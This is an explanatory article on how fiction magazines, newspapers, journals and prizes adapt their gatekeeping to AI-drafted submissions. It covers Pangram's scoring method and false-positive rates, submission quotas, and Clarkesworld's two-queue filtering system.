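# How editors and publishers are adapting gatekeeping to AI-drafted submissions

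## Why cheap drafting strains editorial selection

Gatekeeping in publishing is the process by which editors, reviewers or judges choose which submissions to publish. Fiction magazines, newspapers, research journals, prizes and book publishers all do it, and most reject nearly everything they receive. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to produce a fluent story, opinion piece or research paper in minutes. Within three months, in February 2023, the American science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions because, as Fortune (2023) reported, stories made with chatbots had overwhelmed it. Publishers have since tried bans, disclosure forms, detection software and limits on how much one person may send. They still disagree about whether using AI to write a first draft is a problem in itself.

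### Selection before chatbots

A magazine with open submissions considers work from anyone, even writers without an agent, an invitation or a previous publication. Unsolicited submissions go into a queue called the slush pile, where the first readers are often volunteers. In *The Ballad of the Slush Reader*, García-Rosas, who reads for Clarkesworld, describes the work as mostly unpaid and explains that she makes recommendations to senior staff, who make the decisions.

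The attention a magazine gave each story depended on how many it received. *Transparency in Slush* (Cunder, 2022) described how several magazines read submissions a few months before ChatGPT appeared. At Flash Fiction Online, which publishes very short stories, three trained readers and an editor read each submission, and the magazine had recently capped submissions at 425 a month to keep this up. Clarkesworld was receiving about 1,100 a month. Four or five first readers took 30–40% of these, and two editors read the rest. First readers could recommend against a story without finishing it. An editor writing in *The Kenyon Review* (2018) called this habit "reading toward a 'no'" and explained that since most pieces will be rejected, it makes sense to reject them quickly, and a first paragraph without spark may be reason enough.

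Selective publications have long rejected nearly all submissions. The magazine Clarkesworld accepted about one story in 350, and about one in 35 was a near miss (Sanford, 2010, *Shooting for that 1 in 350 chance*). In 2025, 179 of its 14,805 stories got past the first round, according to its editor (Clarke, 2026, *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*). The opinion editor of The New York Times said her section received at least 1,000 pitches a day (Maher, 2023, *New York Times opinion editor*). It published 113 guest essays that September, less than 0.4% of the pitches.

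Research journals add a second stage, peer review, in which outside specialists read a manuscript and advise the editor. Editors can also reject a manuscript before sending it to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. According to Jiang's *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), desk rejections make up 40–70% of decisions in many business and management journals, and editors often rely on little more than the title, abstract and cover letter. In 2021, the editors of Nature and its sister journals assessed 67,380 manuscripts, sent 10,165 to reviewers and accepted 4,477 (Nature, 2022).

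### What effort used to do

Editorial selection used to depend on submissions taking much longer to write than to reject. A writer might spend twenty hours on a story that a first reader dismissed in five minutes, and a researcher might work for a year on a paper that an editor turned down after reading the abstract. This was hard on authors, but it protected editors, because few people will put twenty hours into something they don't take seriously. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the effort of producing a scientific paper served as a rough filter, and that AI has reduced this effort without equally reducing the effort of checking.

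Online systems made it easier to submit work before AI made it easier to write. When the literary magazine The Cincinnati Review opened an online submission system, submissions doubled to about 5,400, according to its *Notes for the Early Birds*, even though someone still had to write each piece.

Fluent prose was also a usable, if unreliable, sign of quality, because someone who had taken care over the sentences had probably taken care over the plot or the statistics. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, the economist Achim (2026) models what happens when such a sign becomes easy to fake. Researchers in the model know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only the scope of each submission. Ambitious work takes more effort for weak researchers to produce, so as production gets easier, they can more easily imitate strong ones. The editor then has to spend more reviewer time telling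 them apart, or stop trying. Past a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may shrink, even if the editor makes the best possible choices. Reviewers make the problem worse by withdrawing, because they volunteer their time according to how much good they expect it to do.

In Achim's model, the same drop in drafting effort would do no harm if editors could observe quality directly. The harm in the model therefore comes from losing an easy way to guess quality, not from the volume of submissions itself. Reviewers have become harder to find, though, and Achim cites industry data in which the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. But that period begins several years before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot explain all of the decline.

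Ma doubts that AI will reduce the effort of reading manuscripts as it has reduced the effort of drafting them, for two reasons. First, however good the best tools become, careless or dishonest authors can keep using poor ones as long as plausible text gets through. Second, one improvement in generation yields many more manuscripts, and someone has to check each one separately. The second reason seems weaker to me, because software can check a thousand papers in parallel about as easily as it can write them, provided the checks are reliable. Ma cites tests in which automated checkers missed many of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts, but better models could overturn that part of the argument.

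### A worked example

Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 stories a month, of which 10 are good enough to publish, and first readers spend five minutes on each. (An editor from an unnamed literary journal said in Adweek's *Struggling to publish your stories in literary journals?* that first readers could spend only a few minutes on a story.) Suppose also that first readers forward 9 of the 10 good stories and, by mistake, 5% of the others, and that each forwarded story gets a second reading of half an hour.

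If submissions double from 1,000 to 2,000 while the number of publishable stories stays at 10, the extra thousand might be as easy to reject as the first, or they might be polished enough that first readers wrongly advance 10% of them.

| | 1,000 stories | 2,000 stories, extra ones as easy to reject | 2,000 stories, extra ones polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading, hours | 83 | 167 | 167 |
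| Stories reaching a second reading | 59 | 109 | 159 |
| Second reading, hours | 29 | 54 | 79 |
| Total hours | 113 | 221 | 246 |

The magazine publishes the same 9 stories in both cases but does about twice the work to find them. If its readers have only the original 83 hours for first readings, they can either spend two and a half minutes on each story or close the queue after the first thousand and lose about half the good ones. If the original thousand stories took twenty hours each to write, their authors spent 20,000 hours on work that took 83 hours to read. If the extra thousand took five minutes each, their senders spent 83 hours in total, and the readers needed at least that long to read them.

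Jiang calculates that if journal editors keep the number of papers sent to review constant while submissions grow by a factor L, a desk rejection rate of p has to rise to 1 − (1 − p)/L. A top journal that rejects 70% at the desk must reject 85% when submissions double. In Jiang's simulation, academics who keep writing two papers a year then see their acceptances over six years fall from 4.55 to about 3.5. But the simulated editors reject papers with a fixed probability regardless of merit, so this is the outcome if editors cannot tell good papers from bad at all.

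### Can editors still tell?

Editors can filter out some AI-drafted papers before peer review. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, studied 6,957 submissions to Organization Science, a management journal where a managing editor, a deputy editor and a senior editor can each reject a paper before reviewers see it. They scored the abstracts with Pangram, commercial software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Submissions had risen 42% since ChatGPT's release, and text with AI involvement accounted for nearly all of the rise. Editors desk-rejected 44% of papers scoring below 15% AI, 39% of those between 15% and 30%, 57% of those between 30% and 70%, and 70% of those scoring higher. They probably did not recognize the writing as AI-generated.

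Human judgment held up at the journal Gartenberg and colleagues studied, but only because people kept reading the submissions. When the study compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer significant, which suggests that heavy AI use is partly a proxy for who is submitting. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) also points out that the study covers one journal and relies on one commercial detector. The same work cites an estimate for ICLR, a large machine learning conference, where annual growth in submissions rose from 25% before ChatGPT to 59% after, and where acceptance became a weaker predictor of later citations.

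Evidence is mixed on whether polished prose misleads editors. At a panel of journal editors recorded in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), one said that AI let conscientious authors present their work better, which made papers harder to reject at first screening. Another was seeing more incoherent papers and rejecting them faster, though he couldn't say whether AI was the cause. At Organization Science, heavily AI-written abstracts were harder to read. Achim cites a finding by Kusumegi and colleagues that, among manuscripts written with AI help, more sophisticated prose went with lower odds of publication, the reverse of the pattern for human-written ones. Editors who still treat elegant prose as a good sign may now be favouring the wrong papers.

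My example assumes a fixed number of publishable pieces, which could be wrong. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) found that social and behavioural scientists whose writing showed signs of AI help published about 19% more than other authors in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Some of the additional papers may be good research that would otherwise have gone unpublished, and some may be weak work accepted by less selective journals. The publication count alone cannot separate the two. Fiction editors report no such gain. After Uncanny Magazine received 2,800 stories in two weeks, its editor named AI as a big reason and called every story made with it "complete trash".

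### From spelling correction to full drafting

"Using AI" can mean anything from fixing typos with a spelling checker, to having a chatbot reword, restructure or translate a piece, to asking a model to write the text. Text is AI-edited if a person wrote it first and a language model then reworded, corrected or restructured it. Text is AI-drafted if a language model wrote its sentences first, no matter who signs it or how much anyone edits it afterwards.

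STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from a trade association of scholarly publishers, divides AI use into nine classes. The first is refining the language of text written mainly by humans, which excludes generating text from prompts, according to American Nurse. Other classes cover translation, drafting, figures and code. A finished manuscript does not show which class it belongs to. An author who writes rough notes and asks a chatbot to "clean them up" may believe this is editing, even though the model wrote every sentence.

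An editor who wants a rule has to draw a line somewhere on this range, because "no AI" and "AI allowed" both leave most cases open. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) redrew its line within days of revising its Nebula Awards rules in December 2025. The first version excluded only works "wholly written" by language models and required authors to disclose any other use. Members were furious, and the board changed the wording to exclude works written "either wholly or partially" by such tools, as SFWA's *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* records. Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, describes the result as a ban on their use at any point in the writing. SFWA apologized and explained that it had meant to inform voters about the many forms of AI use. Read literally, the new rule may exclude a work because its writer accepted one rephrased sentence from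 a grammar tool that runs on a language model.

### Five responses

Editors have responded in five ways, often combining several. Some prohibit AI-drafted text, and sometimes AI-edited text as well. Some require authors to disclose whether and how they used AI. Some run submissions through a detector and accept some false positives (human writing labelled as AI) and false negatives (AI writing labelled as human). Some ask for process evidence, meaning drafts, notes, time stamps or version histories that show how a text was written. Some restrict who may submit or what they may submit. In October 2026, for example, arXiv, a preprint server that screens research papers for basic standards but does not peer review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month.

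Only the last of these acts directly on the cost of submitting. Gartenberg and colleagues argue that disclosure does not reduce volume and that bans are unrealistic. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, shows how a limit per author can raise the average quality of submissions as well as reduce their number. Suppose an author has M manuscripts, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and may submit K of them. If the author ranks them correctly and submits the best K, their average quality is 1 − (K + 1)/(2(M + 1)). With a limit of two, the average is 0.70 for an author with four manuscripts and 0.86 for an author with ten. Without a limit, it is 0.5 regardless of the number of manuscripts. Under a quota, easier drafting can therefore improve what editors receive, as long as the extra drafts are no worse than the old ones.

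Some evidence supports the ranking assumption. Lawford cites a study in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did, though also a survey in which conference authors typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance when the true rate was about 25%. The alternative to a quota is a submission fee, which lets an author with an unusually strong year send more papers but can shut out people who cannot pay. California Management Review introduced fees in September 2026 after finding its existing caps inadequate.

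Personal quotas also do little when a magazine's extra thousand stories come from a thousand different people. In 2025, Strange Horizons, another fiction magazine, capped the total instead, closing its general window after 1,000 stories. But that kind of cap rewards speed, which favors people who draft with a chatbot.

### What readers are owed

The choice of method reflects a disagreement about what an editor is selecting. One view is that the editor should judge the text and the author should take responsibility for it, because an argument is sound or unsound whoever typed it, and a scientist working in a second language should be able to use the best help available. The other view is that a published piece is also one person addressing another, so readers are owed that person's own words. The New York Times asks in *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays* that submissions "deliver an argument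 in the author's voice", though someone who supervised and approved a machine's draft might claim to meet that standard. Clarke rejects the request that he judge AI stories on their merits. He thinks the output falls far short and objects to how companies built the models, but he adds that his magazine has said it doesn't want such work, just as it doesn't want mysteries or romance, and that writers who ignore this are wasting his time. Neither camp would print a bad AI draft, but they disagree about good ones, which will become more common as models improve.

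## Pangram: the detector behind most recent decisions

An editor who bans AI-drafted text, or asks authors to disclose it, still has to find out who ignored the rule. Most of the public disputes of 2026 depended on results from Pangram, the detector that Gartenberg and colleagues used to score abstracts. Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded its developer, Pangram Labs, in 2023. Its monthly users rose from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 a year later (The Decoder, 2026). The newsletter platform Substack now lets readers scan posts with Pangram, according to CJR's profile of the company, *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026).

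### How Pangram scores a document

Pangram is a neural network trained on pairs of texts. According to the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), the company takes a text that a person certainly wrote and has a language model write a "mirror", a new text on the same subject. Because both texts share a subject, the network has to learn to tell them apart by how they are written. The company then finds human texts that the network wrongly flags and retrains it on them. In *Interpreting Pangram*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) adds that the company also has models partly edit human texts so that the network learns to recognize mixed writing.

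The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) explained how Pangram 3.3.2, released in May, scored the papers submitted to one of its tracks. Pangram splits a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words, so a 3,000-word essay has perhaps ten. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text and flags the window if that probability is above 0.75. The score is the share of the text that falls in flagged windows, so seven flagged windows out of ten give 70%.

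A score of 100% therefore means that every window crossed the threshold. If a chatbot wrote two of the three paragraphs in each window, and that pushed every window past 0.75, the essay would score 100% even though its author wrote a third of it. When the NeurIPS organizers reran the software with windows of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%, though the software also misses more AI text with shorter windows.

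A score of 100% also doesn't necessarily mean that a model wrote the first draft. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the documentation for an earlier version of the detector, defines "fully AI-generated" to include text that a person wrote and a model then rewrote so heavily that the model became the main author. Corrected grammar and other mild changes are supposed to get the label "lightly AI-assisted", and restructuring or added detail the label "moderately AI-assisted". The labels therefore describe how much a model shaped the wording, and don't distinguish AI-drafted text from heavily AI-edited text. Ronacher notes that when people use a chatbot as a writing assistant, their posts often score 100% AI "even though you don't feel like they are".

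Version 4, which came out in July 2026, works differently. According to *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), it labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, joins these labels across overlapping windows, and then adjusts the boundaries to fit whole sentences. Kharisma works for a company that sells AI-written blog posts and runs every draft through Pangram, so the review comes from an experienced user with a commercial interest. Kharisma also warns that the software's "AI assistance score" is easy to misread. The score adds the probability that a text is AI-generated to half the probability that it is AI-assisted. If the software is certain that a person wrote a text and a model polished it, the score would be 0.5, which a hurried editor could easily read as an even chance that a machine wrote it.

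### How accurate it is

Detectors had a bad reputation by 2023, when 14 of them were found to be "neither accurate nor reliable" in a test, according to the news site Indicator. Some treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, but people who use common phrases write predictably too. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues showed that detectors were biased against people writing in English as a second language.

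The most cited evidence that detectors have improved comes from two University of Chicago economists, Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. They then ran everything through Pangram, its commercial competitors GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an older open-source detector. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages. Originality.ai flagged only 0.1% but missed 37% of the text from Claude Opus 4. The open-source detector flagged 95% of the human passages.

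One weakness of this design is that the human passages came from public collections, and Pangram trains on similar public text, so it may have seen some of them before. The research group Epoch AI reduced this risk, but didn't remove it, by using 495 passages published before 2022 from the archives of 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram 3.3.2 flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, and 16 of those were fiction, about a tenth of the fiction passages in the test. Pangram also caught all 297 passages that AI models wrote from a simple request. When the models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10% of the passages overall and 25% of the scientific ones. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. If it hadn't, the 10% would fall to about 6%.

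*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the largest and newest test, used about 36,000 documents from 24 public collections to compare Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose chatbots that had no special training for the task. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English and caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, but the result doesn't favor the company, since it puts chatbots level with its product. The chatbots can also explain their verdicts, and they cost less. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram at its standard price. Readers mocked the magazine Granta in May 2026 for asking Claude whether a prize-winning story was AI-written, but by December it was reasonable to do this.

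Pangram and its competitors do not always agree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), a study that relied on an earlier version of Pangram, compared it with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labeled AI-generated. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. In nearly all the disagreements (108 articles), GPTZero labeled as human an article that Pangram had flagged. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

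### People who read a lot of chatbot prose

Some people can identify AI-written text as well as the software does. In a 2025 study, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer hired people to read 300 articles and say whether a person or a model had written each one. Readers who rarely used chatbots did little better than guessing. The majority vote of five readers who often used chatbots for writing was wrong on only one article, and none of the five had any special training. Pangram's documentation reports that version 3.3 got all 300 right, but Masrour, Spero and colleagues themselves warn in *Pangram 3.3* (2026) against trusting results on public test sets, because a developer can train on them.

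The skill seems to come from exposure, so editors who avoid chatbots on principle may be the least able to spot chatbot prose. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* (2026) draws this conclusion about literary judges. It says frequent readers of such prose learn to recognize pleasant-sounding similes that link something abstract to something physical but have no bearing on the next sentence. A prize can have five such readers judge each shortlisted text, but doing the same for a slush pile, where first readers have five minutes per story, would take five times as many readers.

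### What the false positive figures measure

Pangram's defenders and critics quote different false positive rates, and the figures measure different things. The company's usual claim, repeated in a press release (Pangram, 2026), is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, across its own collections of human text. Masrour and colleagues report rates by genre for version 3.3, from zero on film scripts to 0.49% on poetry. For version 4, the company gives 0.0041%, about one in 24,000, measured on a million samples of English web text. NeurIPS cited "less than 0.1%", an upper limit that it drew from internal and external audits.

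The 0.5% figure comes from Jabarian and Imas, who used it as a cap on false accusations, not as a measurement of Pangram. They set each detector's threshold to stay within various caps that an institution might impose, and only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text. The Argument reported this as a false positive rate of "0.005 or lower", which is true but makes Pangram look worse than it did in the study, where its measured rate at fixed thresholds ran from zero to 0.1%.

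No outside test is big enough to confirm the company's smallest figure, 0.0041%. If a detector flags none of *n* human texts, a standard rule of thumb puts its false positive rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Epoch AI's 495 passages therefore support a limit of about 0.6%, and Desai and colleagues' 9,687 texts support about 0.03%. Kharisma calculates that confirming the company's figure would take about 73,000 human texts.

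### One flagged story among 7,806

Suppose a short story prize receives 7,806 entries written by people, plus some drafted by AI, and the organizers scan them all with a detector that catches 97% of the AI-drafted entries. The table shows what each false positive rate would mean for the people who wrote their own stories.

| False positive rate | Human entries wrongly flagged, on average | Chance of at least one | Share of flagged entries that are human, if 1,000 others are AI-drafted | The same, if only 10 others are AI-drafted |
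|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0041% | 0.3 | 27% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 54% | 0.08% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 7.8 | over 99.9% | 0.8% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 39 | over 99.9% | 3.9% | 80% |

A 0.01% false positive rate is excellent for the organizers, who can expect to accuse at most about one innocent writer. An accused writer needs to know the chance that this particular flag is wrong, which depends on how many entries are AI-drafted. If a thousand are, the flag is almost certainly right. If only ten are, about one flag in 13 is wrong. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, written by someone who runs a community for romance readers, misinterprets the company's rate as a one in ten thousand chance that a flagged text is human. The rate is actually the chance that Pangram flags a human-written text.

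Even the right column of the table is an average over writers. The detector may flag a few people's writing often and most people's never. Kharisma quotes a writing professor who writes comedy, revises every line many times and got a result of 100% AI. If that style triggers the detector, a second flag on another of the professor's pieces adds little evidence, because both flags would have the same cause. The author's own writing from before chatbots is better evidence. If Pangram labels an author's work from 2019 as human and flags the same author's work from 2026, a naturally machine-like style is a poor explanation for the change.

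The same check works for groups. After a writer argued that detectors are biased against Africans, who are taught to write careful English, a blogger tested 150 articles that the Pan African Review had published before 2024. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of them, and that the share of flagged articles rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. This is strong evidence against a general bias, at least for that publication, but it can't show whether any single author used AI.

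### Where the scores are least reliable

Pangram is less reliable on short passages. Jabarian and Imas found that it flagged up to 2.5% of human-written passages under 50 words, depending on genre, and version 4 does not accept texts that short. Masrour and colleagues report that lists, reference sections, templated writing and technical instructions also cause more errors. Version 3.1 flagged 3.5% of human poems in January 2026, which would have meant 273 wrongly flagged poems in a competition with 7,806 human entries. Version 3.3 cut the rate to 0.49% in May.

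Results can also change with the surrounding text. The essayist deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, says that he never uses AI to write or edit. In July a reader accused him over a section of about 300 words in an old essay. Pangram scored that section 100% AI, but it scored the whole essay, about 5,000 words, 100% human. A likely cause is the last stage of scoring. Emi and colleagues write that the software merges windows with similar predictions and removes outliers, so one odd section in a long human essay no longer affects the result. This protects authors from stray errors, but a few machine-written paragraphs in a long human text may go unnoticed, and an author loses the protection when someone pastes in only the suspicious paragraph.

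Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, saw something similar in a handful of trials, where unchanged sentences changed category after the text around them was edited. He presents these as counterexamples, not as an error rate. They mean that Pangram's color-coding of individual sentences deserves less trust from editors than its verdict on a complete manuscript.

Translation fits none of the labels well. If an author writes a story in Portuguese and a chatbot translates it into English, the plot is the author's but the English sentences are the chatbot's. Version 3.1 counted translation as light assistance, while the company's documentation for version 4.1 excludes AI translations from the detector's scope, as Las Vergnas notes. In the company's tests, version 3.3 flagged one in 600 academic texts translated with Google Translate, about eight times the rate for academic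 writing in English. Pangram also misses more AI text in some languages than in English. By the company's own figures, version 4 misses 5.3% in Urdu and 0.34% in English.

Neither the Chicago study nor Epoch AI's had a category for dictated text. A plain transcript should read like the speaker. But some dictation apps use a language model to tidy the transcript, so their users may send editors AI-edited text without knowing it.

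Text from new models can get past the detector until the company retrains it. When Pangram released version 3.3 in May, it acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human in the preceding weeks. A submission that an editor cleared in April might have been flagged in June. Rewriting AI text also lowers the chance of detection, although Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram lost less accuracy this way than its competitors.

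### Sending unpublished work to a detector

Editors who scan a manuscript with Pangram send unpublished work to an outside company. The Argument states that Pangram does not use scanned text to train further AI models. CJR reports that some Substack writers complained that the tool "vacuums up" their data, a claim Spero disputes. Pangram could still keep a copy of a text without training on it. NeurIPS got Pangram to agree to retain nothing, but Kharisma found that the company offered this only on its most expensive plan, for large organizations. A small magazine on an ordinary subscription therefore cannot promise its authors that Pangram deletes their stories.

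Using a chatbot as the detector raises the same question, and the chatbot may also recognize the author. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews that researchers wrote for a machine learning conference in 2020, and it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Recognition depends on how much of a person's writing the model has already seen. Claude Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of 91 stories by unknown writers. A prize that judges entries without names could still keep newcomers anonymous, but a judge who pasted a well-known writer's entry into a chatbot might learn who wrote it.

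### Whether editors should rely on it

The Argument supports screening because, without it, institutions that run on trust reward liars, and honest newcomers lose their places to people who submit machine-written stories and deny it. It says editors can either accept AI-drafted work or filter it out, and that Pangram is now good enough to do the filtering. Whitcomb adds that presenting a machine's writing as one's own is fraud, even when the result is a masterpiece.

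Las Vergnas objects that the origin of the wording is the wrong thing to measure. He imagines two researchers, one who lets a chatbot build an argument and accepts it unread, and another who develops the same argument through long, critical discussion with the chatbot. Both then ask the model to write it up and get identical text, so no detector, however accurate, could tell them apart. The objection is serious for a journal that wants to know whether an author has thought a claim through. It has less force for a fiction magazine that promises readers sentences written by a person, because both researchers would have broken that promise.

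Other critics worry about how constant scanning affects writers. One Substack author described the platform's partnership with Pangram as "guilty until proven human", and The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reported in October that authors were altering their writing because of the tool. This harms writers even when every verdict is correct, and false positive rates don't measure it. An accusation against a winner of the Caine Prize for African writing prompted Emily's newsletter piece *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), which discusses the difference between a tool's general accuracy and its output on a single text.

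People on both sides accept that a score alone should not decide a case. Kharisma quotes a professor who runs the detector only after collecting all the other evidence, as a student's last chance at exoneration, and who says that all 24 cases brought this way in the past year succeeded. But editors with thousands of submissions have to scan first and then ask flagged authors for drafts or version histories, so false positives most hurt authors who kept neither.

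## Clarkesworld: a fiction magazine that rebuilt its submission queue

Clarkesworld also uses software to look for AI-written submissions, but a suspicious result only determines who reads the story. Its editor, Neil Clarke, set up this system in March 2023, a month after chatbot-written stories led him to close submissions. *20 years of trials and tribulations* (Liptak, 2026) reports that the magazine began in October 2006 and reached its twentieth anniversary with 241 issues.

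### Five hundred bans in three weeks

Clarkesworld received dishonest submissions before chatbots. Clarke (2023) writes in *A Concerning Trend* that they had been increasing since early in the pandemic. Some people submitted another writer's story under their own name. Others first ran the story through software that rewords text to hide copying, and in 2021 Clarke received a garbled version of a story from a 1956 magazine. He banned the senders, some of whom complained that they needed the money. There were few enough that they were only a minor nuisance.

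Fast Company Middle East (2023) reported that before October 2022 Clarke banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarized or machine-written stories. He banned 50 in December, just after ChatGPT came out, and almost 120 in January. By mid-February the bans covered 38% of the month's submissions. Clarke told NPR, in an interview carried by WDIY as *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023), that by noon on February 20 the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones. At that rate he expected twice the usual number of submissions by the end of the month. He told Kotaku (2023) that he closed the form on the spur of the moment because he would otherwise have spent the day playing "whack-a-mole" instead of working with real authors.

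Clarke told NPR that the machine-written stories were significantly worse than most of what he had seen in 17 years and that he was never in danger of publishing one. But someone still had to open each of them, and five hundred in under three weeks were enough to make the magazine stop taking submissions.

### Who was sending the stories

Clarke blamed "side hustle" promoters, who told their online followers they could make quick money with ChatGPT and gave them lists of magazines to try. The promoters preferred magazines that paid well and were always open to submissions, so editors with lower rates or short submission windows had much less trouble. Clarkesworld pays 12 cents a word, according to *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers* (Burke, 2024), so a 5,000-word story earns $600. Asimov's Science Fiction pays 8 to 10 cents, and its submissions rose from about 700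 a month to 1,088.

If a chatbot story had the same chance of selling for $600 as any other, roughly one in 350 by the older estimate for Clarkesworld, it would earn less than two dollars on average. In 2023 a chatbot story's real chance was close to zero. Clarke therefore considers many of the senders victims too. He told Burke that the promoters know the method doesn't work and profit from video views or from selling courses. This may explain why bans alone couldn't end the flood, since a promoter loses nothing when an editor bans a follower and can always recruit more.

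### The remedies Clarke rejected

Many literary magazines charge about $3 per submission, and they had largely escaped the flood of AI-written submissions. Clarke thought fees would bring him credit card fraud. They would also break a convention in science fiction that money flows toward the author, and he expected many writers to leave even if he waived the fee for them. He said on social media that paper submissions weren't viable for Clarkesworld either, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023). Jason Sanford, a journalist who covers the genre, told Burke that fees and postal submissions lock out writers who live in developing countries, have low incomes or have certain disabilities.

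Clarke also considered how other editors might respond, such as by opening for only a few weeks a year, inviting authors they already knew, or blocking whole regions that sent a lot of spam. He expected short windows to help only briefly. He worried most about new and international authors, because nearly all of these measures would add barriers for them. Commercial detectors made too many mistakes, and he doubted that any short fiction magazine could afford to run one on every submission. One company was selling a detector alongside a tool to help authors avoid detection.

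### Two queues

The magazine quietly reopened to submissions in mid-March 2023, using a process that was still in place when Clarke described it on his blog in May 2025. Authors must declare that they did not write the story with AI or with its help. Clarkesworld also refuses stories translated by AI, and it repeats the ban on AI writing in its contracts.

An automated check then sorts the stories. Clarke, who also develops the magazine's submission software, wrote the check and regularly changes it as the spam changes. He keeps nearly all of the criteria secret, though he admits that one is whether he has flagged the author before. Stories that pass go into the main queue for slush readers and editors, and the rest go into a queue that only Clarke can open.

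Clarke reads every story in that queue. If he is certain that a story is plagiarized or written by a model, he bans the sender. If he is "only 99% convinced", he rejects the story and flags the author so later submissions get a closer look. If he thinks the software made a mistake, he moves the story to the main queue and checks whether the filter needs adjusting. Clarkesworld has published some of these misfiled stories. The detour delays an author's answer by a few hours to a couple of weeks. Since the magazine doesn't limit how many stories it accepts each month, a delayed story doesn't lose its place to another.

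Because Clarke keeps his filter secret, it is harder to evade than commercial software. Someone who wants to get past Pangram can buy access and reword a story until it passes, but the only way to test a story against Clarke's filter is to submit it and risk a ban. However, the secrecy also prevents anyone outside the magazine from measuring the filter's error rate, which researchers have done for Pangram.

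### What the second queue protects

Clarke says the check is there "not to save time, but rather to act as a pressure valve". In 2023 so many submissions were junk that readers could no longer find the stories they wanted. Someone still has to read the junk, but it no longer interrupts everyone else.

Suppose 700 real stories and 500 generated ones arrive, as in February 2023, and the filter diverts 90% of the generated stories and 5% of the real ones. (Clarke has not published the actual rates.) The main queue then holds 665 real stories and 50 generated ones, so 7% of the stories the slush readers see are generated, compared with 42% without the filter. Clarke gets the other 485 stories, of which 35 are real. At five minutes each, they would take him about 40 hours, though he can probably dismiss the worst ones faster.

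If the filter rejected stories automatically, those 35 authors would lose their chance at publication because of a software error. Under Clarke's system, they wait longer instead. He can therefore tolerate an error rate that would be indefensible for automatic rejection, as long as he is willing to do the extra reading. The filter's errors matter most in months when few generated stories arrive. If 1,100 real stories and only 50 generated ones came in, the same filter would send him 100 stories, more than half of them real.

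Clarke says the second queue has added substantially to his workload, which he accepts because he wants to keep submissions open to unknown writers. He used to hold short submission periods for stories in other languages, with good results, but he has put them on hold because of the work of dealing with AI.

The system is less careful with authors when Clarke remains unsure about them. He rejects their stories. He says these would never have gone further anyway, and that he has seen no sign in his data that false positives have affected final decisions. But he reads the stories knowing that the software flagged them as suspicious. An author whose natural style triggers the filter could face this with every new story, and probably wouldn't learn why.

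### Partly generated stories from the United States

Clarkesworld received 14,805 submissions in 2025, an average of 1,233 a month, which was about 130 a month more than in 2024. These figures exclude stories that led to bans but include those Clarke found merely suspicious, which also rose by about 130 a month. The number of stories he did not find suspicious therefore hardly changed.

In 2025, 179 stories reached the second round, 20 fewer than in 2024. Clarke attributes the drop to editors handling a larger share of the first round, because they are pickier than slush readers and advance fewer stories. When he published the figures in January 2026, acceptances were up by three from 2024, with some 2025 submissions still undecided. He will probably publish the 2026 count early in 2027.

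The early waves of AI submissions were fully generated stories from outside the United States. In 2025 Clarke saw more stories that he thought a model had only helped to write or had translated, and these were more likely to come from the US. Blocking the countries that sent the most spam in 2023 would have shut out honest foreign writers, and it would not stop much of the suspected AI work he receives now.

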